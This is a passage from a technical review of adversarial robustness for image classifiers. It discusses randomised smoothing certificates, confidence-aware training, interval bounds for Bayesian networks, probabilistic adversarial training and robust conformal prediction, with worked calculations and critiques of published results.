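| Mixture of noise and three one-step attacks | 97% | 86% | 70% |
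| Attack generated by a second network | 96% | 81% | 60% |
| Test-time defence | 89% | 83% | 81% |

All of these training methods use similar shares of attacked and unattacked images, so the rise from 14% to 67% seems to come from adding noise to the attack. Arce and colleagues conclude that modelling uncertainty about the attacker makes training more effective. They report similar gains when a network predicts a number instead of a class. On a dataset of wine ratings, PGD raised the typical error from 0.75 to 15.2 for an undefended network, and from 0.79 to 0.90 for one trained against generated attacks.

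The size of the benefit is uncertain because the baseline is weak. The adversarially trained network reaches only 44% accuracy under a one-step attack, the kind it was trained on, and loses nine points of clean accuracy on an easy dataset. That suggests poor tuning more than a basic limit of adversarial training. Arce and colleagues did not compare against the standard form of adversarial training, which uses multi-step attacks.

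Their PGD+ attack also differs from Feng and colleagues' version because, after changing the label, it raises the entropy instead of lowering it. This makes wrong answers easier to reject and often undoes the misclassification. The undefended network was 53% accurate under this attack, compared with 6% under plain PGD. In a separate test on a mixture of MNIST and FashionMNIST images, they lowered the entropy of the unfamiliar images and raised that of the digits. After the system had rejected the more uncertain half, the networks trained against mixed or generated attacks had the highest accuracy. Feng and colleagues had called for this kind of test, though the dataset here is much easier than CIFAR-10.

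## What can be proved about robustness and uncertainty

A failed attack shows only that one attack failed, as the later tests of CCAT and of Bayesian networks made clear. A proof can establish more, but proofs differ in what they cover. Compare three statements about the same photograph of a cat:

- PGD and AutoAttack did not change the label. A better attack may still change it.
- At least 93% of random perturbations leave the label unchanged. One can prove such a statement, but an attacker does not choose perturbations at random.
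- No perturbation with an L2 length below 0.58 changes the label. This is a certificate, and it holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Some theorems about robustness don't fit any of these types. Proposition 1 of CCAT is about clean error on a two-point problem. The vanishing-gradient theorem for Bayesian networks is about the gradient at an image, not the predictions around it.

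### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a classifier g whose robustness can be certified. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to all the pixel values, runs f on many noisy copies and returns the most common label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how large a perturbation can be without changing g's answer. The random self-ensemble also averages over Gaussian noise, but it has no proven guarantee.

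Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and f returns A on a share p > 1/2 of the noisy copies. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of Φ.

1. A perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The label of g changes only if f returns A on less than half of the moved cloud.
2. Nothing is known about f except p, so the proof looks for the worst f that fits this value. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of hypothesis tests, the worst f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ and returns B everywhere beyond it.
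3. In the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian. For f to return A on a share p of the copies, the boundary must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image.
4. Moving the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖ reduces the share of A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
5. This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so R is about 0.58. With the same σ, R is about 0.32 for p = 0.9 and 0.77 for p = 0.999. With more than two classes, the same formula holds if p is the share of the top class, because the other classes together have at most 1 − p.

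The proof assumes nothing about the architecture or training of f. Cohen and colleagues also show that the radius is tight. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a classifier with a flat boundary and the same p whose smoothed label changes. Certifying a larger radius would require more information about f.

The share p acts as the confidence of g, and the formula converts it into a distance. This conversion is not possible for the softmax confidence of an ordinary network.

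### From the theorem to a usable certificate

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on that class's share that holds with 99.9% probability. If this bound is above one half, they use it in place of p in the formula. Otherwise the procedure abstains. Suppose f returns "cat" on 99,000 of the 100,000 copies. The lower bound is then about 0.989, and the certified radius falls from 0.58 to 0.57. If f returned "cat" on 99 of only 100 copies, the bound would be 0.91 and the radius 0.34.

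Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. For σ = 0.25, no image can have a certified radius above 0.95. A larger σ raises this limit, but the noise hides more of the image. The network f therefore has to train on noisy images, and its accuracy still falls as σ rises.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- It covers perturbations in the L2 norm. One can convert it to other norms, but usually at a heavy cost.
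- For each image, there is a chance of up to 0.1% that the sampling was unlucky and the stated radius is too large.
- It covers the exact majority vote over all possible noise. A deployed system sees only a limited number of copies and may have to abstain.
- It says that the label stays the same, not that the label is right.

Certifying an image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 copies, but the system abstained on 12% of clean images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker inside the certified radius can force the system to abstain by bringing the vote close to a tie.

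Overconfidence on adversarial images can also reduce the robustness that one can prove for clean images. *SmoothMix* (2021) reports that smoothed classifiers are usually much more confident on adversarial images than on the clean images they came from. Since g cannot give two labels to the same input, the certified balls around a correctly classified image and a nearby misclassified one cannot overlap. If an adversarial image at a distance of 1.0 has a certified radius of 0.7, the clean image's radius is at most 0.3.

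### Confidence-aware training

Training on noisy images treats every image alike, although some are harder to recognise under noise than others. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2022) uses the link between confidence and radius to decide how much robustness to require for each training image.

1. Make four noisy copies of the image and let p be the share that the network classifies correctly.
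2. Draw a number K from the binomial distribution with four trials and success probability p.
3. Train on the K copies with the lowest loss and ignore the others. At least one copy always counts, so that training can get started.
4. If K is 4, also run PGD on the noise in each copy, within a small L2 ball, and train on the worst result. The target here is a soft label from another network that had already trained on noisy images.

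If the network classifies all four copies correctly, K is always 4 and the image always receives the extra adversarial loss. With three correct copies, this happens 32% of the time, and with two, 6% of the time. The extra loss therefore falls mostly on images for which a large radius is realistic, and the network does not have to memorise copies that the noise has made unrecognisable. CCAT also adjusts what the network must learn, but according to the size of the perturbation instead of the difficulty of the image.

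The table compares this method, CAT-RS, with plain training on Gaussian noise and with the best other method at each noise level on CIFAR-10. The average certified radius counts misclassified images as zero. The last four columns show the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated value. SmoothAdv trains on adversarial examples made to increase the loss of the noise-averaged prediction, and SmoothMix trains on blends that involve adversarial images.

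| σ | Training | Average radius | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian noise | 0.424 | 76.6 | 42.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | SmoothMix | 0.553 | 77.1 | 57.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | CAT-RS | 0.562 | 76.3 | 58.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | Gaussian noise | 0.525 | 65.7 | 42.8 | 22.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.50 | SmoothMix | 0.737 | 61.8 | 49.5 | 37.2 | 19.8 |
| 0.50 | CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 20.6 |
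| 1.00 | Gaussian noise | 0.511 | 47.1 | 33.8 | 22.1 | 9.7 |
| 1.00 | SmoothAdv | 0.790 | 43.7 | 36.9 | 30.5 | 21.4 |
| 1.00 | CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2 | 37.2 | 31.0 | 22.0 |

CAT-RS has the highest average radius at every noise level, but it leads the best competitor by only 2% to 3%. Jeong and colleagues describe SmoothMix, at 0.773, as the previous best for σ = 1, although their own table lists SmoothAdv at 0.790. On 500 ImageNet images, the average radius rises from 1.047 to 1.071. The other recent methods also achieve most of CAT-RS's improvement over plain Gaussian training.

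The average radius can also be misleading. It is highest at σ = 1, even though the network misclassifies more than half of the clean images at that setting, because a few images with very large radii offset the many that have none.

Proven robust accuracy remains far below the accuracy measured under attack. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ perturbation of 8/255 has an L2 length of at most 1.74, so the last row of the table implies a proven robust accuracy of about 22% at that limit. The best RobustBench model keeps 73.71% under attack. Certificates designed for the L∞ norm can do better, but Feng and colleagues note that certified defences guarantee robustness only against much smaller perturbations than the standard tests use.

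Jeong and colleagues also tested the methods on CIFAR-10 images with ordinary corruptions such as fog and blur. CAT-RS averaged 70.1% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for the next best method and 64.4% for Gaussian training. They used only 100 images for each corruption and severity, so small differences for individual corruptions mean little.

### Certificates for Bayesian networks

Proofs based on smoothing do not use the network's internal structure. The alternative is to track the set of permitted inputs through the network layer by layer. *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (Wicker, Chen and colleagues, 2021) does this for Bayesian neural networks.

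They use interval bound propagation, which starts with an interval for each pixel value, such as 0.5 ± 0.1. In a linear layer, the centre of each output interval is calculated from the centres of the input intervals. Its half-width is found by multiplying each input's half-width by the absolute value of its weight and adding the results. For example, a unit with weights 3 and −4 and inputs 1 ± 0.1 and 2 ± 0.1 has an output of −5 ± 0.7. The activation function is then applied to both ends of each interval. At the last layer, combining the lowest possible score for the true class with the highest possible scores for the others gives a lower bound on the probability of the true class.

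The bound is valid but can be very loose, because intervals ignore how the units' values are related. If two units both equal a pixel value x ± 0.1, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives 0 ± 0.2. These errors build up over the layers, so a network may be robust even if the method cannot certify it.

Wicker and colleagues build this bound into the likelihood. For each training image they use

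λ · p(y | x, w) + (1 − λ) · (lower bound on p(y | x′, w) for all permitted x′)

with λ = 0.25. Bayesian inference then favours weights for which both terms are high. PGD could replace the interval bound in training, but it would only estimate the worst case.

They present this likelihood as a well-defined probability. But, as with the label-dependent attacks of Arce and colleagues, the probabilities of the different labels usually add up to less than 1. This weakens the Bayesian interpretation of the weights but does not affect the certificates, which are computed after training.

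One can certify the averaged prediction by storing a fixed set of sampled weights, computing probability bounds for each sample and averaging the bounds. Suppose one sampled network gives "cat" a probability of at least 0.9 and "dog" at most 0.1, while for another these bounds are 0.4 and 0.6. The averaged bounds are 0.65 and 0.35, so the combined prediction is certain to be "cat", even though the second network's bounds alone would not certify it.

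The MNIST and FashionMNIST networks had a single hidden layer of 512 units, and the CIFAR-10 networks had two convolutional layers. The best results came from SWAG, which fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights that gradient descent passes through:

| Dataset | L∞ limit | Best certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | about 75% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.1 | up to 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | about 50% |

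The limit is a third of the usual limit for MNIST and an eighth of the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only around 60%.

The MNIST networks trained on PGD perturbations were about 80% accurate under PGD, but their certified accuracy was 0%. Their resistance to PGD is therefore the only evidence that they are robust. The bounds are loose, so a certified accuracy of 0% does not mean that every image has an adversarial example. Training with interval bounds gave similar accuracy under PGD and made most of it provable.

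The certificate requires the sampled weights to be known and fixed. If the system draws new weights for every prediction, one can only make a statistical statement about how often the guarantee holds. The certificate also covers the label but not the uncertainty. Wicker and colleagues found that their training usually raised the entropy on images from unfamiliar datasets relative to familiar ones, but they measured this on unperturbed images.

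### Certified limits on confidence

The same intervals can certify that a network stays uncertain, by giving an upper bound on its confidence. In 2020, Julian Bitterwolf, Alexander Meinke and Matthias Hein used such bounds for balls around out-of-distribution inputs (inputs unlike the training data).

For this purpose, one takes the highest possible score for each class in turn and the lowest possible scores for the others. If no class can lead any other by more than u anywhere in the ball, then with K classes

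confidence ≤ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−u))

For ten classes, the upper bound on confidence is 0.15 for u = 0.5, 0.45 for u = 2 and 0.86 for u = 4. A rule that rejects all inputs with confidence below 0.6 therefore always rejects the whole ball if u is below 2.6. The bound holds for every point in the ball, whereas the PGD search in ACET can miss points of high confidence.

This certificate holds only for the balls where it was computed, so a proof of low confidence near one photograph of a house number does not cover other unfamiliar images. It also does not transfer directly to CCAT, which needs high confidence at the centre of each ball. A certificate for CCAT would have to guarantee that no wrong class exceeds the threshold anywhere in the ball, while allowing the correct class to exceed it. Stutz and colleagues did not prove such a bound for their networks.

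### Average-case robustness

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a random perturbation of an image leaves the network's answer correct. It can be high even when an attacker could easily make the answer wrong. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier has a flat decision boundary at an L2 distance of 0.5 from an image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 has a typical length of 13.9 but crosses the boundary only 2.3% of the time, because only its component towards the boundary matters. An attacker can move straight towards the boundary, so a perturbation barely longer than 0.5 is enough.

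Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, prove a lower bound on this probability. Let q be the distribution of randomly perturbed images around a clean image and let v be a distribution with density proportional to exp(c · loss), which favours images that the network gets wrong. Their Theorem 2 states that

robustness ≥ 1 − (log Z − H(q) − KL(q ‖ v)) / γ

Here Z is the constant that makes v sum to one, H(q) is the entropy of q, and γ is the smallest value of c · loss on any misclassified image. The formula suggests that a network becomes robust when training pushes the two distributions apart. But by the definition of v,

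KL(q ‖ v) = −H(q) + log Z − c · 𝔼[loss]

so the bracket in the theorem is simply c · 𝔼[loss], the average loss over random perturbations. The divergence, the entropy and Z all cancel.

One can also replace γ with a number. When the network is wrong, another class is at least as probable as the true one, so the true class has a probability of at most 1/2 and the loss is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. This gives

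robustness ≥ 1 − 𝔼[loss] / ln 2

which is Markov's inequality, the rule that a non-negative quantity with a small average can only rarely be large. If the average loss is 0.05, at least 1 − 0.05/0.69, or about 93%, of the random perturbations leave the answer correct. If more than 7.2% of them caused errors, those errors alone would push the average above 0.05. The bound says nothing about the worst perturbation, and it becomes empty once the average loss reaches 0.69.

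Raising a lower bound on robustness does not guarantee that robustness itself improves, although Zhang and colleagues claim that maximising the bound is guaranteed to improve it. The reduction also suggests that training on randomly perturbed images, without any attack, is a simpler way to raise the bound. Their Theorem 5 shows that an idealised version of their algorithm follows exactly the gradient used in this training.

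The practical algorithm instead starts from a random image and takes 100 noisy gradient steps that raise the loss and reduce the distance to the training image. It then trains on the resulting images, weighting each in proportion to exp(−0.001 · loss). A loss five units higher lowers the weight by only 0.5%, so the weights are almost equal and the method is in effect adversarial training with a different attack.

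The table shows some of the results, in percent. PGD is the usual attack with 20 steps at 8/255. The last two columns estimate probabilistic robustness from 100 random perturbations per image at two noise scales. MART is another variant of adversarial training.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | PGD | Random, 0.1 | Random, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Normal | 93.8 | 0.0 | 49.8 | 16.4 |
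| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 82.0 | 45.8 | 95.3 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | MART | 78.6 | 51.3 | 94.3 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Probabilistic | 82.4 | 32.5 | 95.5 | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | Normal | 70.4 | 0.0 | 25.5 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | Adversarial | 49.6 | 24.0 | 92.1 | 59.0 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | MART | 42.6 | 24.7 | 92.0 | 66.5 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | Probabilistic | 50.0 | 17.3 | 92.3 | 67.1 |

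Robustness to random noise is often much higher than clean accuracy, so it is presumably measured only on images that the network classifies correctly without noise. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, probabilistic adversarial training scores 3.6 points higher than ordinary adversarial training at the larger noise scale but 13.3 points lower under PGD. Zhang and colleagues call the 13.3-point drop a nominal decrease, which understates it.

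They credit the weights with much of the improvement. Without the weights, robustness at the larger noise scale falls from 67.1% to 64.0% on CIFAR-100 with the larger network, but it does not fall with ResNet-18. Because the weights are so nearly equal, chance differences between training runs are a more likely explanation for the drop. A comparison with training on random noise alone would be more informative, but the experiments do not include one.

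These results depend little on the theorem. The robustness figures are estimates from sampling, and Zhang and colleagues do not report the value of the bound for any network. An average-case guarantee suits random faults such as sensor noise, provided the assumed noise distribution resembles the real one.

### Prediction sets and robust conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single label, and guarantees that the set contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This probability is called coverage, a term that selective classification uses for the share of inputs the classifier accepts.

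To reach 90% with 999 labelled calibration images that were not used in training:

1. Run the classifier on each calibration image and record the probability it gives to the correct label.
2. Sort these values and take the 100th smallest as the threshold τ.
3. For a new image, return every label with a probability of at least τ.

The proof assumes only that the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The same value, recorded for the new image, is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among the 1,000 values. The set misses the correct label only if that rank is 100 or lower, which happens at most 10% of the time. This holds even if the classifier is badly calibrated or useless, although the sets are then large.

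An attack breaks exchangeability because the attacker perturbs the new image but not the calibration images. For example, if τ is 0.2 and the attacker can push the probability of the correct label below 0.2 on every new image, coverage drops from 90% to zero.

Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee by allowing for the largest change that an attacker could cause. Randomised smoothing provides the necessary limit. Let s(x) be the average probability that a network gives to a label over Gaussian noise around x. Cohen and colleagues cite a general result that a perturbation of L2 length r changes Φ⁻¹(s) by at most r/σ. If the clean image has s ≥ τ for the correct label, the attacked image therefore has

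s ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − r/σ)

Using the right-hand side as the new threshold keeps the correct label in the set whenever it would have been there without the attack. Coverage is therefore at least 90% for every attack within the limit r.

The drawback is that the sets are larger. Suppose σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.2, and the averaged probabilities for an image are 0.62 for cat, 0.21 for dog, 0.10 for deer, 0.04 for frog and 0.005 for each of the other six classes.

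| Attack limit r | Threshold | Labels in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | cat, dog |
| 0.125 | 0.090 | cat, dog, deer |
| 0.25 | 0.033 | cat, dog, deer, frog |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | all ten |

At the standard L2 limit of 0.5, the set contains every label, so the guarantee still holds but is useless. More noise would reduce r/σ and keep the threshold higher, but it would also make the classifier less accurate, which would lower τ and enlarge the sets again.

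Estimating s by sampling requires a further margin for error. With 10,000 noisy copies, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error at 0.019 with 99.9% confidence. To allow for this error, one would have to lower the threshold from 0.033 to 0.014 and make a similar allowance in the calibration values. The small chance that the bound fails also slightly reduces the guaranteed coverage.

The guarantee also assumes that the attacker cannot alter the calibration images and stays within the L2 limit r. It does not limit the size of the sets, so an attacker can still raise the probabilities of wrong labels until the set is too large to be useful, just as an attacker can force a selective classifier to reject. The 90% coverage is an average over images, so it could be 99% for most classes and far lower for one. The guarantee may then do little to stop an attacker who cares only about that class.
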